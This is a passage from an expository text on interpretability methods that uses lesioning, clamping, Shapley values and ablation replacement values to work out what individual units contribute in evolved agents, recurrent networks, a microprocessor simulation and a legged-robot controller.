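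Successful agents switched between two modes, exploring and grazing. They explored in straight lines and ignored items to the side, but when grazing they turned to inspect such items and stayed within a small area. To find out what controlled the switch, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped units and measured the agents' behaviour. They found one unit that set the mode wherever the agent was. They called it a command neuron, a biologists' term for a single neuron that controls a pattern of behaviour. The table gives averages for two agents over 2,000 lifetimes.

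| Agent | Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turns towards items at the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position sensor | Undisturbed | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| No position sensor | Held at 1 | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| No position sensor | Held at 0 | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |
| Position sensor | Undisturbed | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| Position sensor | Held at 1 | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
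| Position sensor | Held at 0 | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |

With the command neuron held at 1, both agents found the food zone as quickly as usual but took about four times as long to get back after leaving it. With the neuron held at 0, both took at least twice as long to find the zone, but the agent with a position sensor returned a little sooner than usual and the agent without one returned much sooner. A lesion alone would have shown only that the agents need this neuron to explore, whereas exciting it showed that its activity can also stop them grazing when they are surrounded by food.

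The switch is clearer in the agent with a position sensor. Clamping changed that agent's rate of turning towards items nearly eightfold, compared with less than twofold in the agent without the sensor.

### What drives the command neuron

Clamping a unit overrides its inputs, so it can't show what normally sets the unit's value. Recordings showed that the command neuron was active away from the food zone and silent inside it, both in agents with a position sensor and in agents without one. The researchers then moved the food elsewhere on the grid. In agents with the sensor, the unit still fell silent in the corner where the food had been, and their fitness dropped to nearly zero. In agents without it, the unit fell silent around the food's new location.

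The agents without a position sensor rely on a short-term memory. Eating silences the command neuron, which stays silent until fluctuating input from other units happens to push it over its threshold. The neuron's strong connection to itself then keeps it active until the agent next eats. The silent periods lasted 4.74 steps on average, so an agent keeps grazing while it keeps finding food and soon moves on when it finds none.

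To test this account, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues replaced the command neuron's activity with the output of a simple rule and left the rest of the network running. The rule silenced the unit after each meal. At every later step, it switched the unit back on with probability p if the agent sensed a wall and q if it did not. With the best values they tried (p = 0.8 and q = 0.1), fitness was 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. This test gives stronger evidence than clamping the unit, because the unit still switches on and off as the agent moves. The result shows that the unit mainly needs to respond to recent meals and nearby walls.

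Some agents had no command neuron. When the food zone lay in the middle of the grid, agents evolved to explore along diagonals. They also seemed to switch between modes, but no single unit controlled the switching.

In one agent without a position sensor, the researchers clamped each unit between the inputs and outputs to its average value, one at a time. Only clamping the command neuron significantly reduced fitness. The other units also contributed, since their joint activity produced the fluctuations that end each silent period. Clamping them individually didn't reveal this contribution because the memory still worked when any one of them was clamped.

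### Predicting the effect of several lesions

The group took up this problem in a 2000 conference paper, *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin). They designed a network of ten units in which the usual methods would go wrong. Three of the units partly duplicate one another, so lesioning them one at a time failed to reveal their importance. Another unit has no significant effect on the output, but its activity correlates with the output so strongly that recordings made it look important.

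Their solution was an algorithm that learns from lesions of several units at once. It gives each unit i a contribution c(i) and predicts the network's performance from the units that remain:

predicted performance = f(c(1)·m(1) + … + c(n)·m(n))

Here m(i) is 1 if unit i is intact and 0 if it is lesioned. The function f can have almost any shape, provided that it never falls as the total rises. The absolute values of the contributions add up to 1.

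The algorithm starts with random contributions. It finds the non-decreasing curve that best relates the resulting totals to the measured performance, and smooths it to get f. It then keeps f fixed and adjusts the contributions to reduce the prediction error. It repeats these two steps until the error stops falling.

In the earlier two-unit network with the capped readout, contributions of 0.5 each fit every lesion if f is −2 at a total of 0, and 2 at totals of 0.5 and 1. The same contributions fit the additive readout if f is 0 at a total of 0.5, and the joint readout if f is −2 there. The contributions therefore don't distinguish redundant units from units that work only together, but the shape of f does.

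For the ten-unit network, the researchers fitted the algorithm to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions. On a test set of 230 combinations, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.998. They also applied the algorithm to three evolved agents, and the correlations across 100 combinations ranged from 0.992 to more than 0.999. It assigned the command neuron a high contribution in all three agents.

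In two of these agents, the memory relied on feedback from the units that drive movement. To measure that feedback, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues cut the connections from those units to the rest of the network but let the units keep moving the agent, much as Hawes and Nolan later separated recurrent from direct effects. The algorithm assigned the movement units substantial contributions in these two and near-zero contributions in the third agent, which doesn't use such feedback.

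Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, developed the approach further and found that it predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single lesions did. They concluded that single lesions are inadequate even for simple neural systems. This is true for predicting the effects of combined damage and for finding units that back each other up, but clamping single units had been enough to find the command neuron and show what it did.

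Aharonov-Barki and colleagues concede that the algorithm would need very large training sets for some contrived networks. For others, no training set would be large enough. Suppose a network needs at least one of h1 and h2 to store a bit, and at least one of h3 and h4 to read it. It fails if it loses both h1 and h2, or both h3 and h4, but survives the loss of h1 and h3, or of h2 and h4.

Because f never decreases, each surviving network would need a higher total than each failing one. One surviving network keeps h2 and h4 and the other keeps h1 and h3, so their totals add up to the contributions of all four units. The totals of the two failing networks have the same sum, so the surviving networks can't both have higher totals than the failing ones, whatever contributions the algorithm assigns.

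### Dividing the effect among the units

*Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced a method that doesn't require a curve like f. It is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

To calculate it for a network, imagine starting with every unit lesioned and restoring them one at a time in some order. Each unit's marginal contribution is the change in performance when it returns. This depends on which units are already working, so the calculation averages it over all possible orders:

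Shapley value of i = (1/n!) · the sum over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of units that come before i in a given order, v(S) is the performance when only the units in S work, and n! is the number of orders.

In the two-unit network with the capped readout, the output is −2 when the bit is 1 and both units are lesioned. Restoring h1 first raises the output to 2, a contribution of 4, and restoring h2 then adds 0. If h2 is restored first, it contributes 4 and h1 adds 0. Each unit's average contribution is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and the two averages add up to 4, the full effect of losing both units, whereas single lesions gave each unit a score of 0.

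This result follows from general properties of the Shapley value. Two interchangeable units receive the same value. A unit receives 0 if lesioning it does not change performance, whichever other units are also lesioned. The values of all the units add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the network with every unit lesioned.

But the Shapley value can't distinguish redundancy from cooperation. Under the joint readout, the first unit to return adds 0 and the second adds 4, so each again receives 2. An extension of the method takes the joint contribution of two units and subtracts what each contributes while the other is lesioned. A negative result indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates cooperation. The table shows this difference for the three readouts.

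| Measure | Capped readout | Additive readout | Joint readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when one unit is lesioned | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction between the units | −4 | 0 | 4 |

Single lesions provide information that the Shapley value averages away. In this network, comparing the single-lesion effect with the Shapley value is enough to distinguish the three readouts.

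The main practical difficulty is that an exact calculation requires measuring performance with every combination of working and lesioned units, and n units have 2^n combinations. Ten units have 1,024, which is manageable. The English language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied has 1,300 units, so its number of combinations is 392 digits long.

Researchers therefore estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders. For each order, they restore the units one by one (or lesion them in reverse) and record every change in performance. Each order requires n + 1 measurements and gives one marginal contribution for every unit. The average over many orders approaches the true value, although halving the sampling error takes about four times as many orders.

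A less obvious problem is that the Shapley value mostly describes damaged networks. When n units are restored in random order, a given unit returns last in only 1/n of the orders, and only those orders measure the effect of lesioning it in an otherwise intact network. The other orders measure its contribution when at least one other unit is missing. This lets the method detect backups, but it can also give a unit a high value for work that is unnecessary in the intact network.

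### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network has 19 nodes and 51 connections. Twelve nodes are inputs, which receive a compressed description of two frames of the game, and six are outputs, one for each possible action. An evolutionary algorithm set both the connections and their weights. The network is recurrent because one output node, number 0, connects back to itself.

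It does not play very well, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for people. When the researchers fed it random noise instead of the game, it still scored 175. About half of its score therefore doesn't depend on seeing the game, but lesions could still measurably reduce the other 162 points.

The researchers silenced each node and cut each connection in turn, and the network played 8,192 games after each lesion. Most lesions of single nodes had little effect. Silencing the input numbered −1 or the one numbered −9 did the most harm, while silencing node 4 or input −5 improved the score.

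Cutting the connection from node 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Puzzlingly, silencing node 0 did no harm, even though it cuts all 11 of the node's connections, including that one.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which required testing about 70,000 combinations of lesions in all. There are 524,288 possible combinations for the nodes and more than 2 million billion for the connections. The study therefore covered all single lesions but only some of the combinations.

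The two methods gave different results for several elements. Node 0 had almost no effect when silenced alone but received the highest Shapley value of any node. The input −4 received a negative value, which the researchers traced to its connection to node 0, although cutting that connection alone made no particular difference. Both methods ranked node 0's connection to itself as the most important.

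The activity of the nodes explains why these two connections matter. Node 0 stands for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without this self-inhibition, node 0 eventually outcompetes the other actions and the agent stops moving. Cutting the connection from input −4 as well removes this excitation, and the agent plays normally again.

Suppose the agent scores 300 when it plays normally and 100 when it freezes. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one the researchers found:

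| Connections in place | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 300 |
| Only the self-connection | 300 |
| Only the connection from input −4 | 100 |
| Neither | 300 |

The self-connection adds 0 if it is restored first and 200 if it is restored second, so its Shapley value is 100. The connection from input −4 subtracts 200 if it is restored first and changes nothing if it is restored second, so its value is −100. Their interaction is 200, because the connection from input −4 causes a loss of 200 on its own but no loss when the self-connection is also present. In the real network, this pair also had the strongest positive interaction.

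Neuroscientists call this pattern the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion reverses the damage from the first. They first described it in cats, and *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* applies a multiple-lesion method to spatial attention, also in cats. Fakhar and Hilgetag show that the effect doesn't require healing or relearning, since their network's weights stayed fixed.

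Their interpretation of the Shapley values is less convincing in places. They take a negative value to measure how much an element worsens the network's performance. But the connection from input −4 does no harm in the intact network, because the self-connection cancels its effect. The input connection's negative value comes only from networks in which other connections are missing.

Node 0's high value is also hard to explain by the same mechanism. Silencing the node removes both the self-connection and the input that it suppresses, so the agent can't freeze in this way. Since silencing node 0 does no harm in the intact network, its value must come entirely from combinations in which other nodes are already silenced. The researchers treat this as a contribution that single lesions missed, but it could equally be one that matters only in networks too damaged to play properly.

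The study also shows that agreement between two measures of single lesions can give false confidence in the ranking they produce. Lesions that changed the correlations between the nodes' activities more also tended to reduce the score more, but the changes in correlation had no relationship with the Shapley values. Both measures come from lesioning one node at a time, so both would miss cases where one node backs up another.

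### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Even a correct ranking of parts may not explain what any of them does. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* illustrates this with an imaginary neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that all the computers with faulty displays have damaged video cards and correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

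Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of this experiment on a simulation that reproduces all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. For each transistor, they checked whether the chip could still start each game and draw its first frame with that transistor disabled.

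Jonas and Kording found that 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games and 186 for only one. Another 1,565 had no effect. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of the 186 might count as "Donkey Kong transistors". If removing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and removing another stopped only Space Invaders, the two results would form a double dissociation.

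Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and no transistor is specific to a game. A fault in one operation will stop only Donkey Kong if no other game happens to use that operation while starting up. The lesion shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but naming the transistor after the game doesn't describe its function well.

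Recording the transistors didn't solve the problem, because the activity of some closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen even though the researchers knew they had no direct role in setting it.

The lesions also differed from those in most of the network studies because the researchers held each transistor permanently on, which is closer to exciting a unit than to silencing it. This would not reveal a transistor that must be on at the critical moment for the game to start. Some of the 1,565 transistors that had no effect might therefore have mattered if the researchers had held them off. As Mueller's argument about redundant units suggests, a fuller test would have tried both.

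### Replies to the analogy

Microprocessors differ from brains and neural networks in many ways. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that people designed the chip, that it has only one type of transistor, and that it lacks the redundancy and robustness of a brain. They argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, so methods that fail on it deserve suspicion when used on other systems.

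This is persuasive as a general warning, but less so about single lesions. A general-purpose processor runs whatever program it receives, so no part of it needs to correspond to any one game. Evolution or training shapes a neural network's weights for its task, so a unit may well come to represent something specific to that task, as the command neuron did. Experiments need to test this in each network.

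Some results from real nervous systems are also encouraging. Jonas and Kording themselves note that removing single neurons in roundworms and flies can have marked effects on behaviour. *Connectomes*, a review of research on nervous-system wiring diagrams, describes a simulation of the whole fly brain in which researchers silence and activate neurons. Experiments on living flies have confirmed predictions from this simulation. But correctly predicting a lesion's effects achieves less than explaining the computation, and Jonas and Kording found that explanation missing.

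"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests choosing behaviours that isolate a single operation. Starting a game involves many operations at once, but if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation, lesions could have shown which transistors that operation needs. The sentence templates in the language-model experiments served the same purpose.

Fakhar and Hilgetag take the microprocessor study as evidence against lesioning elements one at a time, and recommend lesioning combinations instead. This would help with redundancy, but the main difficulty would remain. A transistor's Shapley value for starting Donkey Kong would be specific to that game and wouldn't identify an adder. They accept that the value measures how much an element contributes, not what it computes. They recommend using single lesions alongside other methods to test specific hypotheses, not to map functions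 onto parts.

Kording later worked with both of them on a related method that perturbs several sites to track how each element's contribution changes over time (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*). This could help with units like those in the earlier relay, which matter at one step but not at another.

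Jonas and Kording also mention a demanding standard for understanding a part of a system: describing its inputs, outputs and operation accurately enough that an artificial replacement would work. The transistor lesions fell far short of this standard. The account of the command neuron came close, since an agent whose command neuron followed a two-number rule reached 93 per cent of the best evolved agent's fitness. Clamping identified the unit, but finding the rule required recordings, the experiments with moved food and an analysis of the unit's inputs.

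## Perturbing units in networks trained to navigate, remember and choose

Researchers explained the command neuron by combining recordings with clamping, which is easy to do for every unit in a network of a few dozen. Networks trained on harder tasks often have hundreds of units. If a unit's activity predicted the effect of perturbing it, researchers could record all the units once and lesion only the promising ones. Studies of networks that track a location, follow a sequence or choose between actions suggest that activity alone often predicts this effect poorly, and that it helps to know where a unit's output goes.

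### An agent that stops at a remembered place

Hawes and Nolan trained their agents on a track that runs from position 0 to 200, with a reward zone from 95 to 105. At each time step the agent either stops or goes, and going moves it forward by a random amount. Stopping in the zone earns a reward, and stopping elsewhere brings a small penalty. On half of the trials, an input signals that the agent has reached the zone. On the other half, the "uncued" trials, the agent must estimate its position by adding up its speed over time, which is called path integration.

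An agent could also solve the uncued trials by counting time steps. To test for this, Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds after training. An agent that counted steps would stop about halfway to the zone, or far beyond it. The trained agents still stopped in the right place, so they were using their speed.

Many of the units that encode location have activity that ramps up or down along the track, some towards the reward zone and some away from it. Someone with only the recordings might conclude that the units with the clearest ramps determine where the agent stops.

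### Displacement scores

Hawes and Nolan tested all 512 units of one agent individually. With the speed fixed at 1, they used the lesion described earlier, which cuts a unit's recurrent outputs but not its connections to the output layers. The unit's displacement score is the distance by which this moves the peak of P(stop), the probability of stopping at each position:

displacement(i) = peak of P(stop) with unit i cut − peak of P(stop) in the intact network

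They compared these scores with measures taken from recordings. One was the correlation between a unit's value and the agent's location. Another came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of unit values that vary most during the task. Each sum is a principal component, and a unit's weight in it is the unit's loading.

Units with similar loadings on the leading components can differ markedly in effect, which matches the earlier finding about units with similar activity. Hawes and Nolan conclude that loadings alone can't identify the influential units. They cut one unit at a time, so their result applies to single units.

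However, a unit that makes stopping less likely everywhere without moving the peak scores zero, so Hawes and Nolan also measured changes in the peak's height and width. The fixed speed may also hide some contributions, because a unit that helps correct for variations in speed contributes less when speed is constant.

### Why similar activity can have different effects

A unit's activity depends on the connections coming into it, while its influence on other units depends on the connections going out. Suppose an invented network estimates the agent's position by adding up contributions from many units, all of which rise in exact proportion to the distance covered. The agent stops when the estimate reaches 100. Unit a supplies 20 per cent of the estimate and unit b supplies 1 per cent, only because their outgoing weights differ. If the experimenter multiplies the output of a unit with share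 s by a factor k, the agent stops at

stopping place = 100 / (1 − s + k·s)

| Factor k | Applied to unit a | Applied to unit b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (silenced) | 125 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 116 | 101 |
| 1 (undisturbed) | 100 | 100 |
| 2.25 | 80 | 99 |

If a and b have the same value at every step, they have the same correlation with location and the same loading on every principal component. No analysis of these recordings could distinguish them, but silencing a moves the stopping place 25 times as far as silencing b.

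The connections in the real network suggest that something similar happens there. Hawes and Nolan split the table of recurrent weights, W, into 512 simpler tables that add up to it, which they call modes:

W = σ(1)·u(1)·v(1)ᵀ + σ(2)·u(2)·v(2)ᵀ + …

Here σ(k) is the strength of mode k, v(k) lists how much each unit contributes to the mode, and u(k) lists how strongly the mode drives each unit in return. The lists u(1) and u(2) closely matched the loadings on the first two principal components, so a unit's loading mainly reflects how strongly the two leading modes drive it. The entries in v separately determine how strongly the unit drives the modes. Melander and colleagues distinguish between receptive and projective fields on the same basis.

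The weaker modes also matter more than the recordings suggest. With only the first five modes, the agent earned over 75 per cent of the possible reward at the usual speeds, but it needed at least 224 to exceed 99 per cent. The later modes supply the correction described earlier, which lets the network recover from a sudden change in speed within one step. When Hawes and Nolan tested the agent at half the usual speed and removed the input from these modes to either of the first two, the reward on uncued trials soon fell to zero. Because many modes share the correction, and many units take part in each mode, most single lesions would probably weaken it only slightly.

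### Small groups chosen by their effect

In tests where the agent moved freely and at varying speeds, Hawes and Nolan mostly perturbed units in groups. In one test they zeroed the four units with the highest displacement scores and compared the result with the average from zeroing five random selections of units. In others they perturbed eight of the 512 units at a time, or 1.6 per cent, which is the source of their figure of "less than 2 per cent". Groups this small could predictably shift where the agent stopped if Hawes and Nolan chose the units by their effect, but they needed larger groups when they chose by loading alone.

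Scaling the chosen units' outputs by 0.3 or 2.25 also moved the stopping place. Because the units kept their ramps, this shift suggests that they help set where the agent stops, rather than only keeping the network working, as unit g did in the earlier example.

Two further comparisons held the units' tuning roughly constant. Hawes and Nolan took the 16 units whose values correlated best with location and zeroed either the eight with higher displacement scores or the eight with lower ones. They split the ten units that loaded most heavily on the second component in the same way, zeroing five at a time. Comparing similarly tuned units is a better control than using a random group, because random units differ from the chosen ones in activity as well as in effect.

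The group tests give less information about individual units than the displacement scores do. If zeroing four units shifts the stopping place, one unit may account for nearly all of the shift, or each may account for a quarter. The lesions also differ. The displacement score is based on cutting only a unit's recurrent outputs, whereas in the group tests Hawes and Nolan zeroed or scaled the unit's whole value, which also changes what the output layers receive. A unit with a high score could therefore contribute to the group result partly through its direct effect on the output layers, which the score does not measure.

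### Clamping principal components

Hawes and Nolan also overrode whole patterns of activity. At each step they calculated the values of the principal components, replaced the ones they wanted to control, and converted the result back into unit values for the output layers and the next time step to use. For one component, this amounts to

h′ = h + (c − z)·v

where z is the component's current value, c is the value the experimenter wants, and v is now the list of loadings. Every unit moves in proportion to its loading. With 512 equal loadings, each would be about 0.044, so moving the component by 10 would change each unit by only 0.44. A large change in the component can therefore require only a small change in any one unit.

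In the undisturbed agent, the first two components trace a loop on which each point corresponds to a place on the track. Hawes and Nolan clamped both components at their values for one place while the agent moved along the track. The agent never stopped on the track when the values came from places far from the reward zone, and stopped everywhere when they came from just before the zone or inside it. Even on cued trials, the cue made the agent stop in the right place only if the clamped values were close to those for the zone. So the pattern of activity for the zone is enough to make the agent stop where it normally wouldn't, but the effect can't be attributed to any one unit, because the clamp changes the activity of nearly all of them.

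The amount of activity a component accounts for, like the activity of a single unit, is a poor guide to its effect. The sixth component explains only 4.1 per cent of the variance, but clamping it at zero reduced performance on uncued trials by 93 per cent, while hardly affecting how well a decoder could read the agent's location from the network. The third component, which carries information about speed, seemed unimportant until Hawes and Nolan changed the range of speeds.

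Such a large effect from a minor component might mean that the clamp had pushed the network into a state it never normally enters. Hawes and Nolan checked this for the sixth component and found that activity stayed on the usual loop and single units stayed within their usual range of values. By contrast, multiplying all the recurrent weights by 1.1 cut the reward to 12.8 per cent and drove activity far from the loop. The finding for the sixth component may not hold for the experiment that clamped the first two. Their clamped values came from real places on the track, but the other components kept changing as the agent moved, so the agent may never normally encounter that combination.

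### Testing a cell on its own

*Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* tried to predict the damage from single lesions in another way. The researchers tested each cell (one LSTM unit with its gates) outside the working network. They kept the weights that determine how the cell responds to input, fed it a sudden step and then a sine wave, and measured how strongly its output changed. They expected the cells with the strongest responses to matter most. They then removed the cells one at a time from 128-cell LSTMs trained on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits from a stream of pixels, forecasting share prices, forecasting carbon dioxide levels, and predicting protein structure.

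In the networks for digits and carbon dioxide, removing cells with strong responses tended to do more harm. In the share-price network, the relationship was weaker and came mainly from cells with extreme responses. But the plotted trends are moving averages over 23 cells, so they show that strongly responding cells matter more on average, not how well the method predicts the effect of removing any particular cell.

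In the protein network, the error rate was the same whichever cell the researchers removed. They count this as a success, saying that their measures rated the cells about equally important. The published figures don't fit that explanation well. The responses to the step varied almost as much between cells in the protein network (a spread of 0.54) as in the digit network (0.58), where single lesions did have different effects. They varied least in the carbon dioxide network (0.12), where the prediction worked. Testing a cell in isolation leaves out its outgoing connections, which may account for much of the difference.

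### When training penalises activity

Activity may be a better guide if a network has been trained to avoid it. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, showed networks images of handwritten digits in numerical order, starting from a random digit and returning to 0 after 9. Each of the 784 units received one pixel:

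a(t) = W·h(t−1) + x(t)

h(t) = ReLU(a(t))

Here x(t) is the image and a(t) is each unit's total input. Training adjusted only W, with the sole aim of keeping the total inputs as close to zero as possible. The network can do this only if the recurrent part, W·h(t−1), cancels the next image, so it has to predict which digit comes next.

Ali and colleagues reasoned that a unit whose total input stays away from zero must be doing something useful, because training would otherwise have pushed that input to zero. They used the term "prediction units" for units whose total input was consistently nonzero at the end of a sequence. Across ten trained networks, they found an average of 16.7 prediction units per network, about 2 per cent of the units.

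They then zeroed all the prediction units in a network at once. They measured success by energy consumption, which combines the units' activity with the signals passing through their connections. In the intact networks, energy consumption fell as the sequence went on and the predictions sharpened. After the lesion, it still fell from the first image to the second, but then stopped falling. The networks kept predicting something close to the median of all the digit images, which is the best prediction without information about which digit comes next. Zeroing the same number of other units, chosen at random, had little effect.

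Here the researchers chose units by their activity alone, and the lesion had the expected effect. This doesn't contradict the results from the track, because Hawes and Nolan rewarded their agents for stopping in the right place and did not penalize activity in this way. A unit could therefore stay active while contributing little.

The control lesions silence as many units as the prediction-unit lesion but remove less activity, because prediction units stay active by definition, whereas most other units are near zero when the network predicts well. Ali and colleagues could have compared the prediction-unit lesion with one that removed the same total activity from a larger set of other units.

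The group lesion doesn't show what any one of the 17 or so prediction units in a digit network contributes. But Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,072 units and small colour photographs, and found an average of only 1.8 prediction units per network, with a spread of 0.42. If the spread is the standard deviation over ten networks, eight of the networks must have had two prediction units and the other two must have had one, so the group lesion in those two networks was a single-unit lesion.

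As with the digits, the prediction units had a strong effect and the controls had little. But Ali and colleagues report averages over all ten networks. The results from the two networks with only one prediction unit would show whether a single unit among 3,072 can be necessary for combining evidence over time. A unit whose total input is consistently negative also counts as a prediction unit, but the ReLU sets its output to zero, so silencing it changes nothing.

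### Units for directions and units for landmarks

In agents that choose between actions, a researcher can select units by how closely their activity follows the choice. In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025) trained 20 LSTM agents with 100 units each to find a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Every square contains a different object, and the layout changes on every trial. The agent starts with a rough memory of where the goal and a few landmarks are.

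The agent can move by choosing a direction, such as left, or by choosing a neighbouring object and moving to its square. Both kinds of action lead to the same squares, but choosing a direction suits an agent that knows roughly where the goal lies, while choosing an object suits one that recognises a landmark next to it. When free to use both, the trained agents chose directions on 73.2 per cent of steps and switched to objects mostly near landmarks and the goal.

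Lan and colleagues measured how well each unit's cell state predicted the network's scores for the two kinds of action. They labelled the ten units that best predicted the direction scores "vector" units and the ten that best predicted the object scores "transition" units. The ten units that predicted both kinds of score worst served as "unspecialized" controls. (One figure legend gives 20 units per group, but a test on 600 units is consistent with ten units in each of three groups across 20 agents.) They then zeroed the cell states and hidden states of one group at a time.

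| Actions available | Lesion that cost the most extra steps |
|---|---|
| Directions only | Vector units |
| Objects only | Transition units |

In both rows, the difference from each of the other two lesions was statistically significant. This is a double dissociation between groups. When both kinds of action were available, lesioning the vector units also made the agents choose directions less often, and lesioning the transition units made them choose objects less often.

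The comparison between vector and transition units is stronger than the comparison with the controls. Lan and colleagues chose the units least related to the output as controls, so lesioning them could be expected to do little harm. Ten randomly chosen units would have been a harder test. The vector and transition units, however, are both closely related to the output and differ mainly in which actions they relate to.

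The units' responses to places and landmarks would have been a much weaker basis for choosing them. Of all the units, 22.9 per cent responded to a region of the grid regardless of where the landmarks were, 6.4 per cent responded to landmarks wherever they were, and 65.8 per cent responded to both. Vector units were more likely than the others to respond to a region alone, and transition units were more likely to respond to landmarks. But this association was weak, at about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 (calculated from the published χ² of 62.26 for 600 units), so sorting the units by their responses to space would often put them in the wrong group.

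Each lesion removed ten units, a tenth of the network, so the results can't show that any one vector unit is necessary for choosing directions. All ten might contribute equally, or two might account for the whole effect while the other eight only follow the same signal. Each group is small enough that Lan and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values for its units.

### A robot that catches itself

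The most direct way to account for a unit's outgoing connections is to use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the unit's value changed slightly. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient to find the units that help a simulated four-legged robot recover from a push. A 128-unit LSTM controls the robot. It receives processed signals about the robot's speed, posture, joints and the ground below, and sets the torque of 12 joints every 20 milliseconds.

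Rush and colleagues trained the robot on rough ground and with random pushes, then pushed it sideways with a force of 3.5 times its body weight for 80 milliseconds while it walked. If the push came just as the left front and right hind feet landed, the robot nearly always recovered by swinging its right hind leg far out to the side. Robots trained without the pushes or without the rough ground usually fell.

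To find out which units drove this movement, they multiplied each hidden value by the gradient of the hip torque with respect to it:

score(i) = h(i) · ∂(hip torque)/∂h(i)

They selected the four units whose scores differed most from those in normal walking. They lesioned these units by holding them at their average values over a normal walking cycle instead of at zero, so the units could no longer respond to the push. Recovery fell from 100 to 42 per cent.

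For units on their way to the output, this selection works well partly because of how the network is built. Only one layer lies between the hidden state and the torques. If that layer is a weighted sum, as output layers of this kind usually are, the gradient is simply the weight, and the score is the same product of weight and value that Xin and colleagues used. Holding the unit at its average then changes the torque directly by

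w(i) · (average value − current value)

which is the departure from normal that Rush and colleagues used to choose the units, with the sign reversed. They could therefore predict the immediate effect on the hip almost exactly. What they couldn't calculate in this way was whether the robot would fall, since that depends on how its body and the rest of the network respond afterwards.

The scores predicted units' effects through recurrence less well. Rush and colleagues also overrode the hidden values as they re-entered the LSTM at the next step, and there lesioning units in order of their scores did less harm than lesioning them at random. They attribute this to the scores being small at that point in the network. Another likely reason is that the gradient covers only the hip torque at the current step, while a value that re-enters the LSTM can also affect the torques at many later steps.

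The fall to 42 per cent reflects the combined effect of four units. One of them might be responsible for most of it, or the robot might cope with the loss of any one. Rush and colleagues could find out by testing all 16 combinations of the four units. The result is also specific to the push. When they held all the recurrent values at their averages, the undisturbed robot still walked, at 1.6 metres per second instead of 2. A researcher who tested only undisturbed walking would have concluded that the recurrent units were of little use.

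Rush and colleagues used random lesions to look for further units. They ran 400 trials, each overriding a different random set of eight units, then added eight more units to each set and repeated the trials until they had overridden all 128. For each unit, they calculated the recovery rate across the trials that overrode it. This rate describes a single unit, but like the Shapley value, it averages over networks with other damage. When they overrode the cell states, seven units had noticeably lower recovery rates than the rest.

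Rush and colleagues say only that these seven units may play a larger part, and their caution is justified. The first round overrode eight of the 128 units per trial, so each unit was overridden in only about 25 of the 400 trials. If the true recovery rate was 80 per cent, the standard error for one unit would be 8 percentage points, and about three units would fall at least two standard errors below the average by chance. Later rounds include each unit in more trials, but they build on the same random sets, so they don't provide independent confirmation. Overriding each of the seven alone over several hundred new pushes would be a simple way to check.

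## Telling a unit's contribution from general disturbance

Rush and colleagues held the robot's units at their average values, whereas most of the other experimenters set units to zero. This choice can determine the result, because a lesion can damage the output in two ways. It removes the information that the unit carries about the input, and it puts an unusual value into a network whose weights suit the usual ones.

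Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a unit's activation with another value. "Deletion" is the loss of the information the unit carried, and only this effect shows what the unit contributed. "Spoofing" is the damage caused by the inserted value, which may make the rest of the network respond as if it had received a different input, or may give it a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

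### Four replacement values

Let h(i,x) be the value of unit i on input x, and let v be the value that the experimenter puts in its place. Li and Janson compare these choices, among others:

- zero: v = 0
- mean: v = μ, the average of h(i,x′) over many inputs x′
- resampled: v = h(i,x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random
- optimal: v = the constant a that minimises the average of L(y(x | h(i) := a), y(x))

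Here L measures how far the disturbed output lies from the undisturbed one. All four choices remove the information in the unit's value about the current input, but they differ in what they preserve. Zero preserves neither the unit's usual level nor its usual spread. The mean preserves the level. Resampling preserves both, but it can insert a signal that belongs to another input. The optimal constant is the value that changes the output least, and Li and Janson find it by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step.

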